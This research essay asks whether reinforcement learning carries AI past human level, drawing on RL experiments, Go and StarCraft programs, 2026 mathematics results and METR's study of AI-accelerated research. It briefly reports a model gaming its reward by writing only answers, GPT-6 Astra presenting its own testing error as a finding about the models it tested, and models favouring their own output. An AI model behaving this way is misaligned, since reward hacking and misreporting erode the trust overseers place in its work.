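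The base and RL-trained models differed at only about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens in a typical solution. Using the RL-trained model's tokens at those positions raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the improvement from RL. The RL-trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model start the same way recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

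The later choices contributed more than the opening, and simple rules couldn't imitate them. RL-trained models often write "Wait" before checking their work, so Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried inserting it automatically where the RL-trained model tended to use it, but the base model's score fell from 10% to 4.5%. In the successful solutions they examined, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Making the base model's output less random, so that it favored its own most likely solutions, also didn't help on these problems.

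These results count against the simplest version of the claim that RL only brings out what is already in the base model. If RL just made the model more decisive or taught it a few verbal habits, one of these substitutes should have worked. The base model could follow a better line of reasoning once it was on one, but it often failed to choose that line. Making that choice is a kind of skill, just as picking the right move is a skill that a chess player may lack despite understanding every line of a grandmaster's analysis.

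With 256 attempts per problem, the base model and the RL-trained model both solved about 61%, as the Tsinghua group would have predicted. The mixture of the two reached 67.5%. Its lead over the RL-trained model was statistically clear, but its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. The result suggests that the RL-trained model's choices were useful on problems it couldn't solve alone, and that it did worse relative to the base model at large $k$ partly because its attempts had become too similar. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and this study graded only the answers, so some of the successes in 256 attempts may have been luck.

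The same figures show that RL could improve scores a lot without creating any new ability. The RL-trained model solved about 20% of the problems on one attempt, while the base model solved about 61% within 256 attempts. If RL could make the model reliably solve every problem the base model solves at least once in 256 attempts, its score would triple. Yue and colleagues measured this gap for six RL algorithms and found it large for all of them, so current methods are well below the upper limit even if the base model sets it.

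### Demonstrations first, then practice

Imitation and RL draw on the same computing power, so developers have to decide when to switch from one to the other. Zhang, Neubig and Yue compared several splits of a fixed budget between mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations and RL on the same problems. For problems of that difficulty, spending 80% on mid-training and 20% on RL gave the best pass@1. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage included, spending 20% on mid-training and 80% on RL worked better. The best combination beat RL alone by about 11% on the hardest problems.

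More imitation close to the task therefore makes RL faster, which is the second kind of transfer. It is less clear whether it also raises the performance that RL can eventually reach. With larger budgets, the model that used RL alone after pretraining had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, so enough practice could make up for the missing demonstrations. A mixture of imitation and RL still did better on pass@1.

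A teacher can help most with problems that the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds the limit of what a model can solve by sampling many attempts. A teacher then guides the model on problems near or past that limit, and RL makes the new methods reliable. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models trained this way improved on both pass@1 and pass@256, a result the Tsinghua group did not get from RL alone. But the new methods came from the teacher, so imitation deserves much of the credit for extending the limit. Beyond the human level, the only possible teachers would be other AI systems.

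RL can make a model better than its teacher, though. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of open models, found that fine-tuning on a strong model's solutions was very effective for smaller models, but that a model needed large-scale RL, on problems arranged from easier to harder, to exceed what the teacher's data allowed.

### Robots and unfamiliar tasks

The fourth kind of transfer is spread, the improvement on tasks that earned no reward. In *R³*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested it with a simulated robot arm that pushes eight blocks into patterns on a table. A model with 4 billion parameters looks at the scene, reasons in writing, and issues a short instruction, such as to move the red block left. A separate, fixed program turns the instruction into movement. The researchers trained the model on nine kinds of arrangement and kept five others for testing.

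Gemini 3 Flash, a larger Google model, served as the expert. One version of the small model copied only the expert's instructions. Another also copied the expert's written reasoning. A third copied both and was then trained with RL. The averages below cover the five new tasks.

| Training | Average success on new tasks |
| --- | --- |
| None | 28% |
| Copying instructions | 32% |
| Copying reasoning and instructions | 35% |
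| RL without copying reasoning first | 36% |
| Copying reasoning and instructions, then RL | 40% |

The model trained with both methods beat the one that copied only instructions on all five new tasks, although they were about equal on most of the training tasks. Imitation without reasoning had taught the model to repeat what worked in familiar arrangements. On a task with a diagonal line, this imitation cut success from 35% before training to 17%. RL didn't fully avoid the problem, since the model trained with both methods scored 31%, still below the original 35%.

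Part of the advantage came from reasoning rather than from RL. When Wu and colleagues stopped the finished model from reasoning before it acted, its average on the new tasks fell to about 36%. The fairest test of RL itself is to compare the finished model with the one that had copied the expert's reasoning, which it beat by about 5 points. However, RL training included three kinds of arrangement that the copying model had not trained on, which may account for some of the gain.

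The reward was also unusual because a judge model gave it for instructions that matched the expert's in meaning, rather than for completing the arrangement. This was RL with imitation as its goal. Even so, the model succeeded 69% of the time on one training task, compared with 58% for the expert. The RL data included only the expert's successful attempts, so the model had indirectly received information about what worked.

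The new arrangements were similar to the old ones, such as clearing half the table instead of a quarter. Gains from RL seem to carry over less to tasks that differ more. When Du, Tang and colleagues trained a model with RL on grade-school problems, its strict score on competition mathematics rose by 13 points but its lenient score rose by only 3, so most of what carried over was the answer format. The small models of Bansal and colleagues, described in the previous section, gained nothing outside mathematics. This evidence suggests that gains from RL carry over to tasks that use the same steps in a new arrangement, and that developers who want superhuman ability in a different field will probably have to reward work in that field.

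### From small models to frontier systems

All of these experiments used models far smaller than the best current systems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Kimi K2, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That is 10,000 times as many parameters as the word-problem models and about 1,500 times as much text. Outside researchers can't repeat the Tsinghua comparison on the leading American models, because the companies that make them don't release the base versions.

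RL seems to add more to larger models. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), RL-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a wide lead over their base models as the number of attempts grew to 16, while the lead shrank for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. However, 16 attempts is too few to settle the question, since the Tsinghua group's base models often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. Larger models can also practice on harder problems, because they occasionally solve them. Similarly, in the chess experiments described earlier, the models that had learned more from human games gained more from RL.

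Short training runs are the more serious weakness. RL first teaches a model the format of the answers and how to avoid obvious failures, and most published academic runs end soon after that. Frontier developers train for much longer and on a much wider range of tasks, so the negative results from small models are weak evidence that frontier RL adds nothing new. But more training isn't always better. In one long run by Du, Tang and colleagues, the model's solutions to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because it had learned that it could get the reward by writing only the answer. It still solved unfamiliar problems at normal length.

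The edge-of-competence result is still the most informative about the ceiling, the kind of transfer that Kosoy's plateau depends on. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved the model on problems with 15 to 20. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend using harder practice problems as a model improves, so the problems with 15 to 20 operations could become the next practice set. Their experiments cover only the first step, so they don't show how many times this process would work. But nothing in them suggests that it must stop at the level of the pretraining text.

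Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a steady supply of problems that are slightly too hard for the model, and a reliable way to grade its answers. A program can write arithmetic problems of any length and check every step. Mathematicians can supply open conjectures, and Lean can check the proofs, though each solvable conjecture may be much harder than the one before. In fields such as medicine or management, nobody has a stock of problems that are ranked by difficulty and too hard for the best people, and it may take years to find out whether an answer was right. If RL levels off near the human level in those fields, a shortage of suitable practice is at least as likely to be the cause as a gap in what the model learned by imitation.

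## Whether reinforcement learning carries imitation-trained systems past human level

AI far surpassed the best humans at board games between 2015 and 2017, and at proving theorems in 2026. These two fields provide better evidence on premise 3 than the small language models described above, because the training efforts were much larger. But in both fields a program can check success with little computation, and the AI systems used search as well as learning, so the results are not due to RL alone.

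### Go and StarCraft

Three DeepMind programs relied on imitation to different degrees.

| Program | Level after imitation | Level after RL | Cost of the RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Good amateur | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 | About eight days on 50 graphics processors for an early version, plus the cost of generating games |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No imitation | Beat the version that had played Lee 100–0 | 4.9 million games over three days |
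| AlphaStar (2019) | Above 84% of ranked players | Above 99.8% of ranked players | 44 days on 384 of Google's AI chips |

AlphaGo's network first trained for three weeks to predict the moves of strong amateurs, and got 57% of them right. It then played against earlier versions of itself for a day, and training reinforced the winning side's moves. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only by imitation, a gap of about 240 rating points.

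Search added far more. Before each move, the finished program explored many possible continuations. On DeepMind's scale, the imitator rated about 1,500 without search and about 2,400 with it, before any RL. The program reached about 2,900, a professional's level, when DeepMind added a second network that estimated who was winning. That network depended on RL, because it learned from games the RL-trained player had played against itself. But the imitator was better than the RL-trained player at suggesting moves for the search to explore. DeepMind thought this was because people consider a more varied set of good moves.

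AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Its search usually found better moves than its network chose alone, so DeepMind trained the network to match the search's choices, and the improved network made the next search stronger. After 36 hours of training, it had passed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design purely to imitate human games. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught one outplayed it within a day of training.

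DeepMind's AlphaGo Master started from human games, then trained with almost the same RL method as AlphaGo Zero, and won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. The largest version of AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, later beat Master 89–11. Starting from human games may have made Master weaker, although its hand-designed inputs may also explain the gap. Either way, imitation didn't keep Master near the human level, so premise 3 is false for Go.

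AlphaStar fits the premise better. It played StarCraft II, a fast war game in which players see only part of the map and make thousands of decisions per match. It first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games. It then trained with RL for 44 days in matches among a dozen learning agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. The result was a grandmaster-level player that was not clearly better than the best professionals. Imitation was still essential, because in DeepMind's tests, agents that used RL without human data ended up weaker than agents that only imitated.

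Safety researchers disagree about how much we can learn about language models from AlphaStar. Some think it may be a better guide than Go, because AlphaStar had to carry out long plans and RL took a great deal of computing power just to bring it close to the best human players. Others reply that language models have far more human data to imitate, including data from related subjects. But every StarCraft match ended within the hour with a clear winner, an advantage that most jobs lack.

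### How long it took to cross the human range

In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from MIT, became the first to enter human chess tournaments, where it played like an ordinary amateur. A computer first defeated the world champion in a match 30 years later. Go programs also took roughly three decades to get from beginner level to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol.

Those decades are weak evidence for an imitation plateau, because the chess programs and most of the Go programs relied on search and handwritten rules. The delay mainly reflects how long researchers took to find good methods and fast enough hardware. Once DeepMind had a good method, its program passed the best human players quickly. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best.

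Steven Byrnes predicts a sudden jump to superintelligence in his essay *Foom & Doom 1*. In the comments, he and a critic argued about what this history implies. The critic pointed out that programs took many years to cross the human range in chess and Go, and that imitation and human rules of thumb had brought Go programs fairly close to the top of that range. He expected any new kind of AI to appear first in weak versions, which developers could strengthen with human data, so that it too would cross the human range gradually.

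Byrnes replied with an analogy he called imperfect, in which today's language models correspond to the Go engines before AlphaGo and the kind of AI he expects corresponds to AlphaGo and its successors. In his view, language models, like the old engines, are within the human range in many respects and not much worse than people, but are the wrong kind of system to go much further.

The critic answered that if the analogy holds, language models will automate a substantial fraction of human work before the new kind of AI arrives. The new AI would then need a year or two and vast computing power to beat the best people. That is very different from Byrnes's own scenario, in which a small group reaches that level with little computing power and the world has no time to prepare.

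Byrnes and the critic also disagreed about whether imitation would help the new AI. Byrnes compared it to installing a reflex in a clever woman's brain that makes her repeat whatever she hears others say, which would probably interfere with her understanding. The critic said that training on other people's code improves language models at many other things, and that people learn by imitation too. AlphaGo Master supports the critic, since it started with imitation and still reached superhuman play. AlphaGo Zero partly supports Byrnes, because it did better without imitation.

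The critic also estimated that AlphaGo Zero needed 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from a skilled amateur's level to far beyond the best human, an improvement of 5.5 standard deviations of human ability. A company with a large data center could supply that increase quickly. He expects AI in general to improve more slowly as it reaches the level of top experts, by about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, the same improvement would take almost 40,000 times as much computing power. How long AI stays near human level depends heavily on which estimate is more accurate.

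In the analogy, the useful period comes before the decisive algorithm, and in Go that period was short. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat a professional who had given it a four-stone head start, and two and a half years later AlphaGo beat a professional on even terms. The analogy also fits language models less well than it did when Byrnes proposed it in 2025, because systems built on them now outdo the best mathematicians at proving theorems. The old Go engines never beat the best players at any important part of the game.

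### The mathematics of 2026

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes how quickly AI models improved at mathematics. In 2023 leading models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from high-school competitions, and in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By early 2026 they were solving open problems, though perhaps only ones that no person had seriously attempted.

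AI systems began solving the harder problems in August. OpenAI gave an internal version of its model Astra ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that the model solved them for less than $2,000 each. He notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success.

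In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that solutions of the fluid equations can blow up, along with a version that the Lean proof checker accepts. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), and found the proof in 88 hours.

A month later OpenAI published results on 372 more open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% were proofs of special cases. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the region where they could lie. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic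 employee working with internal Claude models, proved the full Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the zeros in that region have real part 1/2.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026), provides the broadest measure. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In six months, AI or people with heavy AI assistance resolved 32 of the top 100. Mathematicians resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, with a maximum of four in a single year. The recent annual rate is about 16 times that maximum.

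In this one activity, AI arguably meets Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, which is outperforming large groups of human experts. It took about two years to get there from the level of a struggling competition student, with no noticeable plateau at the human level.

### How much of this is reinforcement learning

These results would refute premise 3 for mathematics if RL produced them, but the public record doesn't show what did. OpenAI credits pretraining, RL and alignment work for GPT-6 Astra without saying how much each contributed. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a "step change in performance" of an internal model helped inspire the September attempt. Better RL or better pretraining could have caused that change.

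The September run also used a very large amount of search. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours in total, or about a century. With so many attempts, the run could succeed even if each attempt had little chance of success. In most fields, someone would then have to pick out the one good answer, but in mathematics a proof checker can do much of that work. The agents could also build on one another's partial results, unlike agents working independently.

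The October results are better evidence about the model itself. OpenAI says most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Leech and colleagues put the average at three hours of computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000, which rules out swarms of thousands of agents. The zeta function result was an exception, because OpenAI did not use the standard procedure for it.

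Even a single agent can search, since 10 million tokens are enough for a hundred attempts of 100,000 tokens each. OpenAI also tried the model on about 4,000 open problems, and it fully solved only about 6% of them. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost roughly $1,700 to $17,000, which is still cheap for a result that specialists had failed to find.

The Navier–Stokes system may also have relied on recent human work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on related problems for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, and they had a breakthrough in mid-August. Willison quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had since denied seeing the work and said his prompts could not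 have influenced the model. If the training data included drafts of the key idea, imitation contributed more to the proof than it appears to have.

DeepMind measured what each part of AlphaGo contributed by switching the parts off one at a time. A similar test in mathematics would give a base model the same prompts, tools and budget as its RL-trained version and count the theorems each one proved. Only the AI companies could run this test. The Tsinghua experiments suggest that a base model would do better than most people expect. But those experiments used competition problems, and RL could matter far more for a proof that runs to a hundred pages.

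Some mixture of imitation, RL and search took AI past the best people, and that fact matters most for the length of the human-level period. The exact mixture matters more for predicting results in other fields. If the gains came mostly from search, similar results should appear wherever a program can easily check answers, and much more slowly elsewhere. If RL taught the models a general skill at long, difficult reasoning, more of the improvement should carry over to fields where no program can check the answers.

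### What more reinforcement learning costs

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who compared the returns on RL with those on longer thinking, based his estimate on charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, and for its successor o3. On AIME problems, letting a model use 100 times as much computing power to answer typically raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for RL training raised o1's score only from about 33% to 66%. In the middle of the range, the charts roughly follow

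$$\text{score} \approx c + 30\log_{10} C_{\text{answer}} + 15\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}}$$

where $C_{\text{answer}}$ is the computing power spent on each answer, $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the computing power spent on RL, and $c$ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in RL computing power adds 15 points, so a rise of 60 points takes 10,000 times as much.

Even so, scaling up RL was good value at first because developers had spent so little on it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total training bill by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, ten times as much RL multiplies the bill by 5.5. Ord judged in October 2025 that the leading companies were close to that point. By his rough estimate, a gain as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much RL, which no company could afford.

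Such a curve has no ceiling near the human level, but progress along it could be slow enough to feel like one. A company that quadrupled its RL computing power every year would need almost seven years to reach 10,000 times as much. Progress would continue, but each year's gain would be small unless something else also improved.

Epoch AI pointed out in its reply to Ord that other things have improved. The slope isn't constant either, because better pretraining can make RL more productive, as it did in the chess-puzzle experiments, and better practice tasks like DeepSeek's produce more improvement per unit of RL computing power.

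The mathematical results are a further, rough test. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem eleven months after Ord predicted that RL would soon run out of easy gains. This is consistent with his view, because he expected progress to come increasingly from letting models think for longer, and the solution took 10,000 agents 88 hours. The October results are harder to reconcile with a serious slowdown. In a few hours, one agent solved problems that the models of 2025 had failed to solve however long they thought, so the models themselves must have improved a good deal, whether through RL or pretraining.

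### Where the same models fall short

Epoch AI tested leading models on its staff's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if a person had submitted it.

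The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment. The company that made GPT-6 Astra had just solved a Millennium Prize problem, but in one pilot experiment GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A competent junior researcher would probably have noticed the mistake.

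The gap is closing for at least some models. Hong's November 2026 follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

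Epoch is a single organization whose staff do unusual work, but freelance jobs show a similar gap. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid professionals to do, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, which means the best agent still fell short of the professional on about 84% of projects.

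Mathematics is uneven too. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), Toby Ord argued that proving theorems is only one part of the subject, and not the most important, because someone also has to decide what is worth proving. More statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond could not find the interesting ones by going through them all. Mathematicians find good questions while considering only a tiny fraction of the bad ones, and Ord saw very little evidence either way on whether AI can do the same.

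Ord values the opening of new fields even more. Probability theory dates from the 17th century, though nothing fundamental prevented the ancient Greeks from inventing it. Euclid could have understood the main ideas behind curved and higher-dimensional geometry in an afternoon, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Nobody has a good benchmark for this kind of work, so nobody has a reward that could train AI to do it. If AI has this skill, Ord thinks it must have picked it up by accident from mathematical texts or from practice at proving things.

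Ord argues for the importance of questions by counting bits of information. If a theorem takes 500 bits to write down, the question of whether it is true already contains 499 of them, and the answer adds only one. This shows that questions can contain a great deal of information, but it is a poor guide to how much of the work lies in asking them. The proof can be thousands of times longer than the question, and finding it may take most of the effort. Asking about Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis hadn't brought people close to an answer.

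Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities Ord describes, so a system can go very far without them. Patel also accepts that AI's progress has been skewed toward work such as finding counterexamples, but the counts don't support this. Leech and colleagues classify only 21% of the October results as counterexamples. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results and about a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

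Some of the proofs show a modest form of originality. One October result is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had got stuck trying to find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and the model found a proof that doesn't need such a definition. The paper on the zeta function, by contrast, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Neither result has opened a field like probability theory. This record fits well with Byrnes's distinction between combining known ideas and building up new ones over years, though a few months is too short to tell whether any of these results will lead to a new field.

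### A separate human level for each field

Because AI's abilities are so uneven, it reaches human level at different times in different fields, and it can be far past that level in one field before it reaches it in another. Under the definitions from Genewein and colleagues, the date of human-level AI depends on when AI catches up in a typical field, while the date of superintelligence depends on the slowest fields.

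An invented example shows how much this matters. It counts years from when AI first matches an ordinary person at any of five kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Matches an ordinary person | Beats large groups of experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proving theorems | Year 0 | Year 3 |
| Programming | Year 1 | Year 5 |
| Office research | Year 4 | Year 9 |
| Laboratory science | Year 6 | Year 14 |
| Running a company | Year 8 | Year 16 |

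AI matches people at most of these kinds of work in year 4 and beats the experts at all of them in year 16. The human-level period lasts 12 years, although no single kind of work takes longer than eight. When the period begins, AI has already been superhuman at proving theorems for a year. During a long period of this sort, AI's ability relative to people would vary across kinds of work, whereas Kosoy's original picture might suggest that AI would be about as capable as people at everything.

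The differences between fields seem to follow the supply of practice and reliable checks more closely than the amount of human work to imitate. Management, for example, has plenty of writing to imitate but few reliable checks. This fits the weaker version of premise 3, that RL makes AI superhuman in particular areas without supplying everything general superintelligence requires. It also means the two years AI took to cross the human range in theorem proving are probably close to the fastest case.

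The date when AI reaches human level depends on the system as well as the field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but scored slightly below Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index. Someone who can send each task to the best model for it will have something close to human-level AI before any single model reaches human level.

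## What would end the human-level period, and how soon

RL on top of imitation has taken AI past people in mathematics but not yet in most office work. If this progress slows in fields where success is hard to check, the length of the human-level period will depend on the other routes to superintelligence. These include teams of AI copies that improve themselves, AIs that do AI research, and a new learning algorithm, which AIs might help to find. Premise 4 is that these routes would be slow too.

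### Amplification and distillation

One critic of Kosoy's proposal thought that teams of copied imitators would soon end the plateau. The critic compared near-human imitators to uploads, which are hypothetical computer copies of human minds. A developer with one good imitator could run many copies, organize them into teams and use the teams to produce a better imitator.

The method is amplification and distillation. In amplification, a team of copies of the model works on a question for longer than one copy would, dividing up the work and checking the results. In distillation, the developer trains the model to give the team's answers directly. A team of copies of the improved model then starts another round. AlphaGo Zero's network improved in a similar way, by learning to match the results of its own search.

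Suppose one copy solves 20% of a set of hard problems in an hour, and a team of 50 solves 40% of them in a week. If distillation worked perfectly, one new copy would solve 40% in an hour, and the next team would start from there. If distillation kept only a tenth of the gain, one new copy would solve 22%, and the developer would need many expensive rounds to make much progress.

Kosoy doubted that distillation would work well enough. Her case for imitation assumes that the learner can represent the person it copies, and a team working for a week is a far more complicated process than one person. For example, a team could forecast the weather by doing millions of sums, but training one copy on the finished forecasts wouldn't teach it to forecast without doing the sums. A larger model could represent more of the process, but she thought this would be no better than running the original faster.

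The critic answered that copies could learn the team's reasoning as well as its answers. Human writing leaves out most slow, deliberate thought, so a model trained on it has to infer how people reached their conclusions. Imitators could write out their reasoning, explain it and summarize it. The critic thought that the main obstacle was building a good enough dataset of such reasoning, and that the learning algorithms of the time were otherwise sufficient.

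Kosoy saw no strong reason why this would lead to superintelligence. Some reasoning can't be sped up without proportionally more computing power, while a completely different algorithm might reason far better. An imitator also can't distinguish the features of a line of thought that help reach the goal from those that are just one way of phrasing the thought, so it has to learn both. That could be much harder than learning to reach the goal.

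RL has since weakened this last objection. A reward for the right answer doesn't depend on phrasing, and developers now train models on written reasoning, much as the critic suggested. DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 on the best outputs of its own RL stage, which is very close to amplification and distillation. But in Go and mathematics, an external check determines whether the team's answer is right. Where no such check exists, a team that shares a mistaken belief would pass it on to the next model.

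### Compute overhang

The critic also argued that the plateau could end even if amplification doesn't produce superintelligence. If developers can run near-human imitators at faster than human speed, technology will advance faster, including AI. For the plateau to last, the imitators would have to run no faster than people and stay less effective than very intelligent people. The critic concluded that the plateau depends on whether there is a compute overhang, meaning that as soon as a new AI exists, there is enough computing power to run many copies of it or to run it much faster than a person.

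Kosoy agreed that this was the major factor. A rough calculation shows why the overhang is likely to be large. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about three times as much computing power to learn from a token as to write one. The computing power used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4 on 33 trillion tokens could therefore write about 100 trillion. A person who thinks at ten tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year produces 72 million, so 100 trillion tokens would cover about 1.4 million years of work. Chips are less efficient at writing tokens than at training, so the true figure might be several times lower, which would still be hundreds of thousands of years.

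The calculation assumes that an AI needs about as many tokens as a person to do the same work. Kosoy pointed out that an AI lacking some ingredient of intelligence might need far more computing power to reach superintelligence than one with every ingredient. A developer could then have enough computing power for a million imitators and still be far from superintelligence. In that case, the overhang would be small because the ingredient was missing.

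### Expert data and long projects

Kosoy's other reason for a longer plateau was the shortage of competent AI researchers to imitate. The imitators could be numerous and fast but not much use for the AI research that would end the plateau.

She suspected that long projects would need especially large amounts of data. Records of human work reflect outside events, such as a machine breaking during an experiment or a colleague leaving halfway through a project, as well as the person's thinking. The learner can't model all these influences, so it needs enough examples for them to average out. Each example must also be as long as the stretch of coherent thought it is meant to teach. A thousand years of recorded research contains about 2 million separate hours of work but only a thousand year-long projects. AI might therefore automate tasks that need only short stretches of coherent thought well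 before it could do research. Making progress also requires going beyond the records, which could make the problem worse.

This bottleneck looks less serious than it did in 2020. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. METR used to estimate that this length doubled every seven months, or rose a little more than threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts the recent rate at about tenfold. If models can now complete 20-hour tasks, a hundredfold increase to 2,000-hour projects would take two years at the new rate and almost four at the old one.

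The same post predicts that the rate will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing power. The prediction implies that much of the recent speed came from scaling up RL. If so, models are learning to stay coherent mainly by practicing, and don't need thousands of records of people doing year-long projects. But a program can score most of these tasks. A research project is still much harder to practice when nobody knows for months whether an idea was any good.

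### Groups that outdo their members

Genewein and colleagues think a large collective of AIs could surpass human level even if no single member did, much as a company can build an aircraft that no employee could build alone.

Genewein and colleagues expect these collectives to grow very quickly. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, spending on them grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. At that rate, 10,000 agents would become 10 million in three years. After ten years, a developer could run ten billion AIs for every one it can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. They warn that each of the three rates is uncertain, so the total could be much higher or lower.

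A larger group helps more when its members make different mistakes. Suppose each copy gets 20% of its decisions wrong, and on half of those every copy makes the same mistake. A vote can fix the other half, but even a million copies will get 10% of decisions wrong. Copies of one model have the same weights, unlike people in a large organization, who have different training and experience. Epoch AI found that models prefer their own output to better human work, which makes it more worrying to have them check one another.

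Developers can reduce this problem by mixing models from different companies, or by giving copies different information and jobs. They can also use outside checks, as in the Navier–Stokes run. Collectives will probably do best on work that divides into parts that are easy to check. Adding copies helps less when the whole project depends on a judgment that all of them tend to get wrong.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

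AI research is the work that matters most for premise 4, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now provides direct evidence about it. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's overall judgment that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main measure is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different analyses of the data give figures from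 1.1 to 2.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, while other factors probably influenced the initial rise in late 2025. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described signs that it may soon be able to.

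There are reasons to be cautious about the doubling. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the best models. Most importantly, outsiders can't check the central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

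In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. That is much harder to argue when the internal models are included. He also notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

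Anthropic had published its own figures in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its index sorts research tasks by how much of the work AI does, from none to all. By August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

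The method makes the 26% figure hard to interpret. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records and internal messages and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. That model might overrate Claude's contributions. Even if its ratings are accurate, the last few percent of the work could include the most important decisions.

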